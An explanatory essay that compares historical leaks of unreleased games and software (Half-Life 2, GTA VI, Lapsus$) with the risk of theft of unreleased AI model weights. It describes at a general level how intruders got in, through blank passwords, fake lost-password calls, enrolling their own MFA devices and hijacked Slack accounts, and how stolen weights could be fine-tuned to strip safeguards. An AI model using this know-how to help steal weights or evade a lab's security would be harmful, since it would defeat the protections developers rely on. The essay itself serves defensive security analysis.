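# Leaks of unreleased games and software, and what they show about protecting unreleased AI models

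## What can be stolen before release, and how one case can inform another

Software companies spend months or years developing a product before release, and for much of that time the product exists on their computers. A leak happens when someone gets part of it without the company's permission. Well-known cases include the theft of the game Half-Life 2 in 2003, the Grand Theft Auto VI leak of 2022, and the break-ins at Nvidia and Microsoft the same year by a group called Lapsus$. AI companies also hold unreleased products, some of them more capable than anything they sell. How much they can learn from the older thefts depends on what the thieves took, how they reached it, and how good the evidence is.

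### Source code, builds and weights

Source code is the human-readable text that programmers write to make a program. Other software turns it into a build, which is a runnable version of the program from one moment in its development. A game studio may make a new build every day, many of them broken in some way.

A thief with a build can run it, film it and pass it on, but changing it is slow because it doesn't include the readable source code. Someone who steals the source code can study how the program works, search it for security flaws, copy its techniques and look for passwords that a programmer left in. But to play the game they must first make a build, which for a modern game requires the artwork, the sound and the right tools as well as the code.

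An AI model has no exact counterpart to either. Its weights are a file of numbers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study from the US research institute RAND, defines them as the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI. "Learnable" means that the developer's computers adjust the numbers repeatedly during training until the model performs well. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

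To a thief, a model's weights are more like a software build than source code, because they can be run but don't reveal how the developer made them. Unlike with a build, though, a holder can change the model's behaviour fairly easily by training it a little further (fine-tuning). In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn that a thief could fine-tune away the safety measures, automate AI research of their own, or misuse the model on a large scale without the developer's safeguards. Stolen training code would be less immediately useful, since the thief would still need the data and a great deal of computing power to produce a model from it.

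Models also come in versions, much as games come in builds. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a published account of the model's abilities and risks), the AI company Anthropic says it takes snapshots at various points in training and keeps a "helpful only" version that has no safeguards. Someone who copied that version would not need to fine-tune it to remove safeguards.

### Three kinds of loss

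Copy theft is taking a copy of the asset itself, as when an intruder took the source code of Half-Life 2. The AI equivalent would be an employee or intruder copying a model's weights to a server outside the lab. In both cases the company still has its own file, so nothing looks missing, and it cannot get the copy back.

Someone with query access can use a model without holding its weights, through a chat window or an endpoint, the network address that receives requests and returns answers. A rough parallel in games is a test version streamed from the publisher's own servers, which a person with a borrowed tester's login can play while receiving only the picture. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a handful of contractors, employed by firms that label data for it, who had used a security hole to get an API key, a string of characters that lets a program send requests to a model.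 According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was then unreleased and available only inside the lab and to chosen partners. They took no weights, so after Anthropic cut off this access they had only whatever answers they had saved.

Labs rely on this difference. In an October 2023 post quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said it gave outsiders access to its most capable models through an API to keep control of the weights and source code. The post named one exception, its technology partner Microsoft, which did receive weights. This is third-party access, meaning access held by suppliers, contractors, partners or testers, and it gives a thief a second organisation to target.

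The remaining kind of loss is information about the product. A clip of an unfinished game can give away its setting and characters long before the publisher planned to announce them. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft blog post in which Anthropic described its model Mythos, its worries about the model's hacking ability, and a plan to give early access to organisations that could use it for defence. The draft revealed this information but did not give readers a way to run the model.

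Some knowledge is worth much more than a spoiled announcement because a competitor can build with it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. There is no single file to lock away, because these insights sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some would fit into a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The study counts 44 routes of attack, and its main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means letting people see only the insights they need for their own work.

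Once a game is on sale, its plot is no longer a secret and anyone can buy a build, but a lab that sells access to a model through an endpoint still has to guard the weights after release. Delaney and colleagues think that stealing a model in internal use is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a public one. Theft before release is more dangerous mainly because the model may be stronger than any the thief could pay to use, and because the versions staff use may lack the usual filters.

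### Accounts, sessions and chat

Thieves often start with somebody's account, which may be several steps away from what they want to steal. An employee normally logs in with a password and, if the company uses multifactor authentication (MFA), a second proof such as a tap on a phone prompt or a hardware key. Many companies also use single sign-on, where one login at a central service gives access to mail, chat, code storage and other systems. Staff then have fewer passwords to manage, but a thief who captures one login may be able to get into all of those systems.

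To save users from repeating these steps for every click, the system gives their browser or app a session token, a small piece of data that keeps them logged in. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, base the continuity of a session on possession of a secret issued at login. A thief who copies a valid token may therefore not need the password or the second proof.

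Social engineering means getting access by deceiving or paying people instead of breaking software. For example, a caller might pretend to be from the IT desk and persuade an employee to approve a prompt on their phone. Attackers often follow this with lateral movement, which means moving from the first account or machine to others inside the same organisation.

Workplace chat tools such as Slack make that second step easier. Colleagues use them to share links to internal systems, drafts, screenshots and even passwords and keys, and the messages may stay searchable for years. In 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced that a 25-year-old Californian, Ryan Mitchell Kramer, had agreed to plead guilty to hacking a Disney employee's personal computer, obtaining login information and downloading confidential company data through that employee's Slack account. 404 Media put the stolen data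 at 1.1 terabytes and traced the infection to a malicious extension for ComfyUI, a popular program for making AI images.

### Why labs let staff use unreleased models

Labs generally give many people access to a new model before launch, and the first reason is testing. Delaney and colleagues describe weeks or months of internal evaluation and revision before a possible release; for OpenAI's GPT-4, this period lasted roughly six months. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems, and announced it publicly on 7 April. Outside testers, including government organisations, also received the model for evaluation.

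The other reason is that staff want it for their jobs. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list the sensitive work that labs give to models: AI research, engineering, producing training data, evaluating other models, and maintaining infrastructure. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* for the news site Infobae, reports from Anthropic's securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Engineers increasingly direct and review, and in the third quarter each contributed on average more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that about 30,000 agents, instances of a model that work through tasks with some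 independence, were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August.

Those figures cover all versions of Claude, including released ones, but staff also use unreleased models heavily. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that employees used for coding, agent work and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release. Such a model may stay unreleased for as long as it exists. Withholding its best model from its own engineers would slow a lab's work on the next one, so a lab seems unlikely to do that for security alone.

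Little is public about how many people can use such a model or in what order they get access. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, found too little information to tell whether labs widen internal access in stages, as they often do with outside users. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are.

But an engineer can send requests to a model through an internal endpoint without having access to the machines that store its weights, and a lab can limit how many accounts have that access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in 2026 the company cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. So a thief with an ordinary lab employee's login could probably query the model and learn about it,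 but would probably have to get into other systems to copy the weights.

### Comparing one theft with another

The analogy between a game studio and an AI lab may hold for one part of a theft and fail for another, so it is more useful to compare four points separately than to ask whether the two are alike overall. The points are how the intruder got in, how far that first access reached, what the intruder took, and what harm followed.

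The Disney case is a reasonable test of how well one leak can inform another. Kramer got in through a malicious extension on an employee's own computer, and a researcher who tries out AI tools at home could fall for the same thing. One Slack account then led to more than a terabyte of data. Whether that would happen at a lab depends on how freely its staff can browse each other's channels. The case is less informative about what could be stolen. Chat holds plans, documents and perhaps a key or two, so the case is a fair warning about lost knowledge, but model weights would not normally be in a Slack channel. Kramer also threatened to leak personal information, which would hurt the people concerned but is almost no guide to what somebody might do with a stolen model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself.

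The evidence also has to be judged piece by piece. An intruder's own account is often the best source on how they got in, because nobody else saw it happen. But intruders like to appear clever or remorseful, and some tell the story years later. Court records are more reliable but usually cover little, because prosecutors have to establish the charges and do not have to explain the victim's security. Kramer's plea agreement, for example, covers one count of accessing a computer and obtaining information and one of threatening to damage a computer. It did not need to include an explanation of why a single account gave access to so much. If the police never identify anyone, there may be no court record.

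The victim usually knows most about how far an intruder got, because it has the logs. But it also has customers, investors and lawyers, and so has reason to describe the damage narrowly. Anthropic's statement that the contractors took no weights may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it, and any company's "we found no evidence" is only as reliable as its records. Government reviewers can question several parties and compare many intrusions, but they study break-ins that succeeded, so they learn little about how often the same lax practice did no harm. Press reports come out fastest and sometimes reveal what no company would have announced, though they may rely on unnamed people whose motives readers cannot judge.

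Stolen material is easiest to identify when it appears online, where anyone can examine it. Harm is the hardest of the four points to establish. Victims have reason to give a high figure in court and a low one to shareholders, intruders have reason to play the harm down, and a rival who learned something from the files won't say so.

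## Half-Life 2, 2003: the intruder's account and Valve's statement

Half-Life 2 was the sequel to Half-Life (1998), one of the best-selling PC shooters of its time. Valve, a studio in Bellevue, Washington, had worked on it since 1999. In March 2003 Gabe Newell, Valve's co-founder and head, promised the game for 30 September, but it wasn't ready by then. On 2 October the game's source code appeared on the internet, and a playable version followed on 7 October. Newell published a first explanation within hours of the leak, and the intruder, a young German programmer called Axel Gembe, later gave his own. The two accounts disagree in places, and there is no public forensic report to resolve the differences.

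### What Valve noticed

Newell explained the leak in a short post on a fan forum, which Gibson reprinted in *Half-Life 2 Source Leak* for the gaming site Shacknews. He wrote that somebody had been getting into his email since around 11 September. Valve discovered this by comparing its mail server traffic with his travel schedule. His computer then began to misbehave. He found no virus, wiped the disk and reinstalled everything, but the suspicious activity on his webmail continued for about another week. Around 19 September somebody copied the source tree, the folders that held the game's code. At some point somebody also installed programs that recorded keystrokes on several Valve machines, and normal virus scanners did not detect them.

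A year later, Keighley's *The Final Hours of Half-Life 2*, published on GameSpot, gave a fuller version from Newell. A private email between Newell and one of his programmers had turned up online. Newell thought someone had worked out his password, so he changed it. Then he found strange software and hidden partitions on his disk, unusual spikes in traffic on the company's servers, and similar software on at least 13 other computers. He ran round the office telling people to disconnect, and started pulling cables out of the walls. Valve was still finding infected machines on Saturday 4 October, two days after the code came out, according to a CNN report reproduced in Thomas (2003), *Playable Version Of 'Half-Life 2' Leaked*.

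The earliest trace of the intruder that Valve found was from 11 September, when someone started opening Newell's mailbox. A mail log can't show how long the intruder had already been elsewhere in the network. When Gembe wrote to Newell in February 2004, he claimed to have been inside for about six months, following the game's development daily. If that is true, he got in around the spring of 2003.

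Newell also guessed that someone had installed the keystroke recorders through a flaw in the preview pane of Outlook, Microsoft's email program. He called this speculation, applied it only to the recorders, and did not explain how the intruder first got in. Within five days, others had extended his guess to the whole theft. The day after Newell's statement, the programmer Willison (2003) wrote in *Outlook not so good* that the leak almost certainly resulted from recorders installed that way. By 7 October, CNN was reporting an Outlook flaw as a possible explanation for the break-in to Newell's email.

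### The account with no password

Gembe's version is quite different and less flattering to Valve. He eventually told his story to the journalist Simon Parkin, whose profile of him appeared on Eurogamer. Kotaku describes it as the story of a devoted fan who made a bad mistake. Combine OverWiki's *Half-Life 2 leak*, an article in a fan-written encyclopedia, describes the route into Valve's network in some detail from Gembe's side.

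He wanted to learn about the sequel and did not expect to get anywhere. Valve's network looked secure from outside, but its name server, which translates names into network addresses, gave a list of the company's systems to anyone who requested it. He found a server within Valve's range of addresses that belonged to Tangis, a wearable computer company managed by Newell's brother Dan. Valve had no firewall between that server and its own internal network, so anyone who got into the server could also get into the network.

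Inside the network, the machine that checked all logins had an account named "build" with a blank password. (The name suggests an account for producing builds automatically. If so, no employee would have logged in to it regularly and noticed the blank password.) From there Gembe cracked other passwords and soon had full access. He read design documents and notes. As weeks passed without anyone noticing him, he explored further and found the source code, which he downloaded on 19 September.

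That date matches Newell's, but this is weak confirmation because Newell's post had been public for years and anyone retelling the story could have taken the date from it. The fan article also gives no footnote for its description of the route. Some of the details, such as what Gembe expected to find, could only have come from him.

The blank password is better supported, because Gembe described it long before he spoke to Parkin. The Escapist recounts that in March 2004 several Valve managers spent 40 minutes on the phone with him, in what he believed was a job interview. According to the technology site Neowin, he told them that he had entered through an account with no password, then used scanning software and flaws in programs running on web servers to get root access, which is complete control of a machine. He was trying to impress a possible employer, and a blank password would be an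 odd thing to invent for that purpose, since it makes the break-in look easy. The link through Tangis has less support, because neither short report of the call mentions it.

Gembe and Newell could both be mostly right. Someone who controls the server that checks logins can usually install software on the computers that rely on it, so Gembe's route could explain the keystroke recorders without any flaw in Outlook, though it doesn't rule the flaw out. Gembe's account of how he got in deserves more weight, because he was describing something he had done, while Newell was guessing two days before Valve had finished finding the infected machines.

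People in the industry were surprised that an outsider could reach the code at all. Ratan (2003) reported in the Wired News article *Game Biz Mystified by Code Theft* that game companies often kept code and artwork on machines with no internet connection because they feared piracy.

About a week after the source tree was copied, somebody else used social engineering to get confidential information out of Valve by email. Rainier (2003), in *'Half-Life 2'*, described a transcript dated 27 September in which the owner of a Half-Life 2 fan site convinced a Valve employee that he was someone else. According to the transcript, some people at Valve wanted to distribute the game from player to player, to reduce the load on the company's download servers. The employee also said that Valve had no software for verifying email, so a skilful hacker could fake a sender. Rainier's description doesn't connect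 the fan-site owner with the theft, and Gembe's method didn't require deceiving anyone at Valve.

### Code first, then a playable game

The first reports suggested the loss was limited. Willison put the leaked code at 100 megabytes, small enough to spread easily even in 2003. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing the BBC, said it included the sound system and the physics engine but no graphics or levels. That was too little to play the game, though perhaps enough to help people cheat at it online. Ratan also reported that the art and sounds apparently had not been stolen, and found several people in the industry who doubted the theft mattered much. Gifford Calenda, who had run development teams at Electronic Arts, thought companies overrated the value of secret code, because programmers change jobs and take their ideas with them. An unnamed executive expected rival studios to stay well away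 from the stolen files.

On 7 October, Christophe Ramboz, an executive at the game's publisher, Vivendi Universal Games, told Reuters that the thieves had taken a third of the source code. A playable version was circulating the same day. CNN pointed out that building a playable version from incomplete code would be extremely hard, so the thief had probably taken more than Ramboz believed.

The early reports were probably accurate about the files posted by then, but they were a poor guide to what Gembe had copied, which included levels and artwork as well as code. According to Combine OverWiki, he took the main line of development and left the many side branches. The game did not run on his computer at first, and he had to change the code to get it working in a basic form. The version that reached the public was clearly unfinished, and two of the three graphics modes in its menu did not work.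 But it included parts of the demonstration that Valve had shown at the E3 trade fair that May, and a pack of maps from various stages of production leaked with it.

Gembe also had material from other projects. *Half-Life 2 Code Stolen* (Jenkins, 2003) mentioned code for Team Fortress 2, another unreleased Valve game. The publishers Sierra Entertainment and Vivendi Universal Games listed four affected games in their *Answer, Affirmative Defenses and Counterclaims* (2004), filed in a lawsuit with Valve: Half-Life 2, Team Fortress 2, Counter-Strike 2 and Counter-Strike: Condition Zero. They cited press reports, so the list is not separate evidence. Gembe also had at least some internal documents, since he later sent Newell the plan for the E3 demonstration to prove who he was.

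It is less clear who put the files online. The playable version came with notes by someone calling himself "Osama Bin Leaker", and Keighley treated him and Gembe as the same man. Gembe admitted the break-in but denied publishing anything, and Combine OverWiki attributes the release to a friend of his. The leaker claimed to be exposing Valve's dishonesty about the release date and called the E3 demonstration a fake. Newell dismissed that as an excuse. He thought the thieves released the files because Valve had detected them.

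Whatever the motive, the build showed that the game was far from finished on 19 September, eleven days before its promised release date. Newell had been hiding this for months.

### The fake job interview

Newell had asked the public for help in his first post, and fans responded. Two of them ran a website that traced the files from one poster to the next. One of the pair recalled in a 2014 online exchange with Newell, which Kotaku Australia reproduced, that he was still at high school at the time and that the FBI at one point accused them of the hack. On 13 October 2003 they named the hacker as "Ago", an alias of Gembe's. Newell thanked them warmly but said that the FBI could not tell Valve which leads had resulted in the arrest, so it isn't known whether the fans identified Gembe before investigators did.

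On 15 February 2004 Gembe emailed Newell under the name "Da Guy", claimed the break-in, complimented the team and attached two unpublished files. Newell answered in a friendly tone and, over the following weeks, suggested that Valve might hire Gembe as a security consultant. The Register's *Half Life hacker refused FBI sting bait* (2008) reports that Valve kept up the correspondence at the FBI's request, interviewed Gembe by phone, and then invited him to a second interview in the United States, where agents planned to arrest him.

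Gembe never went, and the sources disagree about why. According to Keighley, Gembe was so keen that he asked to bring his father and brother, but the plan collapsed because the German government objected to Valve luring a German citizen abroad for arrest. The Register reports that Gembe declined the offer. Keighley wrote within months and had Newell's account, while The Register was following a later Wired report.

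German authorities arrested him in the spring of 2004. *Half-Life code leak could be due to the Phatbot trojan*, published by HITB that May, says the arrest was over Phatbot, a malicious program for controlling networks of other people's computers. He got bail after a week but had to hand over his passport, and the press connected him with Valve only afterwards. The Register reports that prosecutors charged him with the Valve hack and a court gave him probation, but Combine OverWiki states that the charges had nothing to do with the leak. Both accounts would be roughly right if the case covered the break-in and not the publication, but that is a guess. Pinsent Masons reported in 2004 that Valve had also announced arrests in several countries, without any names that would show who else had taken part.

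Half-Life 2 went on sale on 16 November 2004, and its development files have continued to leak since. Combine OverWiki records the release of a set of internal Valve repositories in January 2023 and a more complete copy of the Half-Life 2 repository on 15 November 2026. It treats these as separate leaks and doesn't connect them with Gembe.

### The delay and the $250 million

The theft appears to explain the delay, because someone stole the game just before its release date and it came out more than thirteen months late. Valve encouraged this reading at the time. The fan who helped run the investigation remembered being furious because Newell had told players to expect major delays due to the leak. Pinsent Masons also said the game was postponed to the summer of 2004 to allow time to change the code.

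But the game was already late before the leak, so the leak did not cause the first postponement. Newell admitted to Keighley that by July 2003 it was "pretty obvious" that September was impossible. On 29 July Vivendi told retailers to expect the game for the holidays instead, but Valve kept publicly confirming the September date until late August. Valve announced the delay on 23 September, nine days before the code leaked.

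Ramboz said in October that the theft would push the game back four months, to April 2004, but Valve did not confirm that. The state of the work suggests that the game would have missed Christmas 2003 anyway. Marc Laidlaw, the game's writer, remembered that it still had a lot of empty spots at Christmas, and the team could not play it from beginning to end until March 2004. Newell said that Valve lost "a fair amount of time", mainly because his staff were stunned and lost focus for some weeks, and less because they had to rewrite code. That seems believable, and it would account for a small part of the thirteen-month delay.

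The publishers doubted that the theft had caused the delay. In their filing they wrote that Valve had first indicated a release in May 2001 and had now postponed the game again, "purportedly due to the theft". According to GameSpot's *Valve vs. Vivendi Universal dogfight heats up in US District Court*, they claimed that Valve had held its games back to coincide with the launch of Steam, its new online shop. They also alleged that Newell had told the press in October 2003 that Condition Zero was finished when it was not, and that Valve's marketing director had privately said this was an attempt to draw attention away from the leak. These accusations came from an opponent who wanted money and rights from Valve, and no court ruled on them. Valve's *Press Release* (2005) announced a settlement between the two sides that dismissed all claims.

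The $250 million in damage sometimes cited in retellings of the case is very hard to reconcile with figures from the time. Keighley gave the cost of the whole five-year project as $40 million, so the theft would have cost more than six times as much as making the game. Development cost a little over $1 million a month, so some weeks of lost work would come to perhaps $1 million or $2 million, and even Ramboz's four months would come to not much more than $4 million. Whatever Valve lost by earning its money later would come on top of that.

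The $250 million figure could only come from lost sales. Newell had once hoped to sell more than 15 million copies in three years, for over $700 million. A loss that large would mean that the leak drove away more than a third of the buyers he hoped for, even though the leaked build was broken and many fans may have tried it before buying the real game. The publishers claimed that people were selling pirated copies around the world, but they gave no number. Keighley wrote only that the theft might have meant millions in lost revenue.

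Valve did come close to financial ruin in these years, but PC Gamer attributed this to the lawsuit with Vivendi. Its account drew on a documentary for the game's twentieth anniversary.

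## Grand Theft Auto VI, 2022 and 2026: court records and an unsolved second leak

Grand Theft Auto VI is a crime game from Rockstar Games, a studio owned by the US publisher Take-Two Interactive. Fans had been waiting for it since the previous game in the series came out in 2013. In September 2022 Arion Kurtaj, a 17-year-old from Oxfordshire in England, broke into Rockstar's systems and posted about 90 videos of the unfinished game. The evidence is better than in Valve's case, because prosecutors described the break-in to a jury in 2023 and Kurtaj pleaded guilty in November 2026. A second leak began in August 2026, three months before the game went on sale, and its source is still unknown.

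### A hotel room in Bicester

Kurtaj belonged to Lapsus$, a loose group that hacked into companies and tried to extort money from them. By September 2022 he was on bail over attacks on the phone company BT/EE and the chipmaker Nvidia, and the police had taken his devices. Other hackers had revealed who he was, so the police moved him to a Travelodge in Bicester for his safety.

He had no computer there. He used the television in his room and a Fire Stick, a small device that plugs into a TV to stream video, according to The Independent's *GTA 6 leaks hacked using hotel TV and Amazon Fire Stick*. TechRadar's *Teenager involved with hack which led to GTA 6 leak, court finds* also lists a new phone, a keyboard and a mouse.

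This probably didn't take remarkable technical skill. A Fire Stick can open websites, and someone who logs in as a member of staff doesn't need a powerful machine, because the files are on the company's servers. The phone may also have mattered more than the television, since the device prosecutors matched to Rockstar's logs was an iPhone.

### The lost password

The prosecution described several steps that the intruders took before Kurtaj got into Rockstar's Slack (Insurance Journal, 2023). On Friday 16 September, they pretended to be an employee or contractor who had lost or forgotten a password. They tried a former employee's login, which failed, and then used an account linked to a contractor, which worked. Once inside, they used the former employee's login again, this time to reach a part of the system associated with game development.

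Oddly, the same login failed from outside and worked from inside. One explanation is that Rockstar closed the person's main account when they left, but nobody removed their name from an internal system's separate list of users. If so, the company missed the step needed to protect the game.

Rockstar's logs also showed that the device used for "the enrollment" was exactly the type and specification of iPhone that police later found in the hotel room. Enrolling a device usually means registering it with a company's login system, often so that it can provide the second proof for MFA. Whoever believed the story about the lost password may therefore have also let the intruder register his own phone. If so, MFA would not have stopped him, because the prompts would have gone to him. This is the most likely reading, but it rests on the single word "enrollment" in the trial report.

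The prosecution's account, as reported, leaves unclear who fell for the story, where the intruders found the former employee's login, and how they got into Slack. If Rockstar used single sign-on, the contractor's account might have given them access to Slack along with everything else. In another version, which comes from a single anonymous source, Kurtaj used phishing to trick an employee of Rockstar's Indian studio into giving away their login. The trial reports don't confirm this. Rockstar could probably clear up most of these points, but it declined to answer questions about how the intruders had got in so easily.

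Days before the Rockstar break-in, Kurtaj had used similar tactics against the digital bank Revolut and the ride-hailing company Uber. According to Tobin (2023), who covered the trial for Reuters, he accessed information on around 5,000 Revolut customers and attacked Uber two days later. Because one teenager breached three large companies in such a short time, the break-in is hard to blame on carelessness peculiar to Rockstar.

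It is also uncertain whether he acted alone. Tobin describes the September attacks as a solo spree, but Insurance Journal says that other, unknown members of Lapsus$ took part in the Rockstar theft. Anyone who helped may have kept a copy of the stolen files.

### Three days inside

Kurtaj started downloading the day after he got in. He then posted videos on a fan forum under the name TeaPotUberHacker, a reference to his attack on Uber. Leaks on this scale were so rare that some people doubted the footage was real.

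He then posted a threat in Rockstar's Slack. Tobin says it went to all staff, and TechRadar reports that he introduced himself as an attacker. AOL's *British teenager behind GTA 6 hack receives indefinite hospital order* reports that he told the company to contact him on the messaging service Telegram within 24 hours, or "I will start releasing the source code".

By Monday 19 September Rockstar had cut off his access and reported the theft to the FBI. Police went to the hotel on the evening of 22 September and found an iPhone 13 Pro Max partly under the bed covers.

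Three days is much shorter than the six months Gembe claimed to have spent inside Valve's network, but it isn't clear that Rockstar's monitoring was the reason. The trial reports don't say whether anyone had noticed Kurtaj before he published the videos and wrote to the staff. A thief who wanted to quietly keep the code, or sell it to one buyer, would have done neither. Kurtaj also needed only about a day to find and copy what he wanted, so a company that took even a weekend to react would have been too late to prevent the theft.

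### How much source code came out

Kurtaj downloaded videos, design documents and source code, according to the prosecution. The videos are the easiest to establish, because thousands of people saw them and jurors watched some in court. Reports agree that there were about 90. They were recordings of the game in development, and the trial reports don't describe him taking a playable build.

The reports are much less clear about the source code. Insurance Journal says that the hacker leaked "some of it", but the sentence covers the videos, documents and code together. AOL says he posted source code on the forum as well as clips. Tobin mentions only his threat to release the code, as do later reports that draw on the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings criminal cases in England and Wales. He may have posted a sample to prove that he had the code, which would make all these reports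 roughly true. But they don't establish how much he published, and there is no good basis for saying that the whole source code of Grand Theft Auto VI came out in 2022.

It is also not known who still has the code. At the time of the 2023 trial, the police could not unlock the iPhone because Kurtaj refused to give them the PIN, so they could not check whether the phone held copies of the code or messages to people who had received it.

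### From a jury finding to a guilty plea

Psychiatrists judged Kurtaj, who is autistic, unfit to stand trial. The jury at Southwark Crown Court therefore decided only whether he had done what the prosecution said, not whether he was guilty. On 23 August 2023, after seven weeks, it found that he had done so on all 12 charges. City of London Police list six computer misuse offences, three of blackmail, two of fraud, and one of failing to comply with a section 49 notice, a legal demand for the key to protected data. The charges covered his earlier attacks as well as the one on Rockstar.

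Kurtaj did not testify. His lawyers argued that the evidence linking him to the attacks was too weak. Some of it was weak on its own, since a great many people owned the same model of iPhone, but prosecutors combined it with internet addresses, emails, Telegram chats and the similar methods used in the attacks.

On 21 December 2023, Judge Patricia Lees gave him a hospital order with no time limit. The Star's *Teen who leaked ‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ as part of Lapsus$ gang* (2023) reports that the judge thought he was still fixated on hacking and likely to offend again. The order allowed a mental health tribunal to release him, although headlines said he would be in hospital "for life".

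Kurtaj's hospital order lasted about two years. In January 2026 a court agreed to end it so that prosecutors could try him on the original charges, according to *GTA 6 hacker sentenced to seven years and released the same day* (Markovic, 2026). While he waited in prison, staff caught him with a mobile phone. Prosecutors said he had used it in March to send a mocking message to 999, the UK emergency number.

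On 16 November 2026, Kurtaj pleaded guilty to six charges at Woolwich Crown Court. On 23 November, Judge Mark Turner set a nine-year term and took off two years for the time under the hospital order. Kurtaj, by then 21, had already spent about four years in custody, so he was released on licence the same day to serve the rest of his sentence in the community under conditions. The Express Tribune's *UK 'Grand Theft Auto VI' hacker gets 7-year sentence* (2026) reports that the judge told him he was "obviously a very talented young man" and should not waste his talents by going in and out of prison.

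The pleas largely settle who did it. Reports of them list Rockstar among the companies he admitted hacking, and a police detective said that he had "finally admitted his involvement". The pleas do less to confirm how he did it, because someone can admit to breaking into a company without agreeing to every step the prosecution describes. The prosecution's description remains the main source on the lost password and the two borrowed accounts.

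### Three figures for the cost

Daniel Emerson, Take-Two's chief legal officer, told the jury in 2023 that the company had spent over $1.5 million on legal and communications firms and over $2 million on other outside suppliers, and that senior employees had lost hundreds of hours. GamesRadar's *Hacker behind GTA 6 leak will be confined to "a secure hospital"* reports that by the sentencing that December, the total had risen to $5 million, plus thousands of hours of staff time. In November 2026, however, Judge Turner said that Rockstar had spent $1.5 million dealing with the hack, excluding wider commercial consequences.

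The lowest figure matches Emerson's estimate for lawyers and communications, so the judge may have counted only that part. Or the court may have used a smaller sum that both sides could accept once Kurtaj had decided to plead guilty. Later bills could account for the rise from $3.5 million to $5 million. None of the reports explains the differences.

All three figures cover only the response to the break-in. They don't include any value for the stolen code, or for the surprise Rockstar lost when the public saw the game more than a year before the first official footage. Emerson told the court that a leak like this "would spoil our marketing", but the trial reports give no sum for that harm.

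Even so, these figures are far more useful than the $250 million sometimes quoted for Half-Life 2, because a company officer gave evidence about actual bills. They are also small compared with Grand Theft Auto VI's retail sales, which The Express Tribune puts at $3.79 billion on the first day, or about $5 million every two minutes. The game might have sold more without the leak, but 90 rough clips from four years earlier probably did not put off many buyers.

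Uber lost about $2.8 million in the same series of attacks, though nobody took an unreleased product from it. Much of the expense in cases like these seems to come from the intrusion itself, because the company has to pay people to find out where the intruder went, regardless of what he took.

### Cyberleek

The second leak began in August 2026, when the game was nearly finished and someone using the name Cyberleek started publishing new clips. Some of the material suggested that Cyberleek had a playable build or knew somebody who did. Losing a build would be more serious than the 2022 leak, when the public saw only recordings. Whoever had the build could keep making new clips even after the company fixed the security flaw, as long as the build runs without connecting to the company's servers.

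Take-Two's market value fell after the leak and later recovered. The fall is a poor measure of harm because it reflected investors' fears at the time rather than a sum the company had to pay. The rebound suggests that investors came to see the leak as less damaging, although share prices move for many other reasons, especially just before a company's biggest release in years.

Subpoenas (legal orders to hand over information or give evidence) followed, but they have not led to a public finding on who Cyberleek is or where the material came from.

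In November, files from the Xbox version appeared online without the executable, the file that starts the program. People could search them for artwork, sound and other content, but could not run the game directly. This was almost the reverse of the first Half-Life 2 leak, which had code but no artwork or levels.

The files do not show how they were leaked. An outsider could have broken into the studio's systems, as Kurtaj did. The leak could also have come through another company, since several usually have access to a large console game in its last months of development. The console's maker has to test it, and outside firms may check it for bugs or translate it. An employee's account is another possible source. Without a court case or a statement from the company, there is no sound way to choose between these explanations. Kurtaj is an unlikely suspect, since he was in custody when the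 clips began to appear, and the reports of his sentencing do not connect him with them.

### Staff accused of leaking

In the autumn of 2025, Rockstar dismissed more than 30 of its own staff in the UK and Canada, accusing them of sharing and discussing confidential information in a public forum. Their union disputed this, saying that they had been talking in a private online group for union members and that Rockstar was punishing them for organising.

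If the company is right, this leak differed from Kurtaj's because the staff already knew the information and didn't need to deceive anyone or use someone else's login. Better checks on lost passwords would not have prevented it. But the accusation comes from an employer defending its dismissal of staff, and the dispute is partly about whether the group was public at all. The accusation is therefore much weaker evidence of a leak than the clips that Kurtaj and Cyberleek put online, which anyone could watch. The dismissals came about ten months before Cyberleek's first clips, and there is no public evidence of a link between them.

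## Nvidia and Microsoft, 2022: what the victims reported

Seven months before the Rockstar break-in, Lapsus$ stole files from Nvidia, which designs graphics cards and AI chips. In March 2022 the group took source code from Microsoft. Information Age reported that a UK jury later found two teenagers, one of them Kurtaj, responsible for a string of hacks, including the one on Nvidia. But the trial revealed little about how the group got into Nvidia, so most of the evidence on these two thefts comes from the companies' statements and from the thieves, who talked about them a lot.

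### A gang with 45,000 subscribers

Lapsus$ became known in December 2021, when it tried to extort Brazil's Ministry of Health. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a news site about computer crime, it specialised in stealing data from big companies and threatening to publish it unless they paid. Lapsus$ didn't use ransomware, which many extortion gangs use to scramble a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. A company with good backups can recover from ransomware, but backups can't stop a thief from publishing stolen data.

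The group was also unusually public about its attacks. It announced break-ins, posted stolen files and advertised for insiders on a Telegram channel that had more than 45,000 subscribers by March 2022. By then it had also claimed to have breached Samsung and the games company Ubisoft. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that the group had reached Okta, a company that runs logins for other businesses, through the laptop of an engineer at an outside supplier. Okta said the attackers might have seen data from about 2.5% of its customers.

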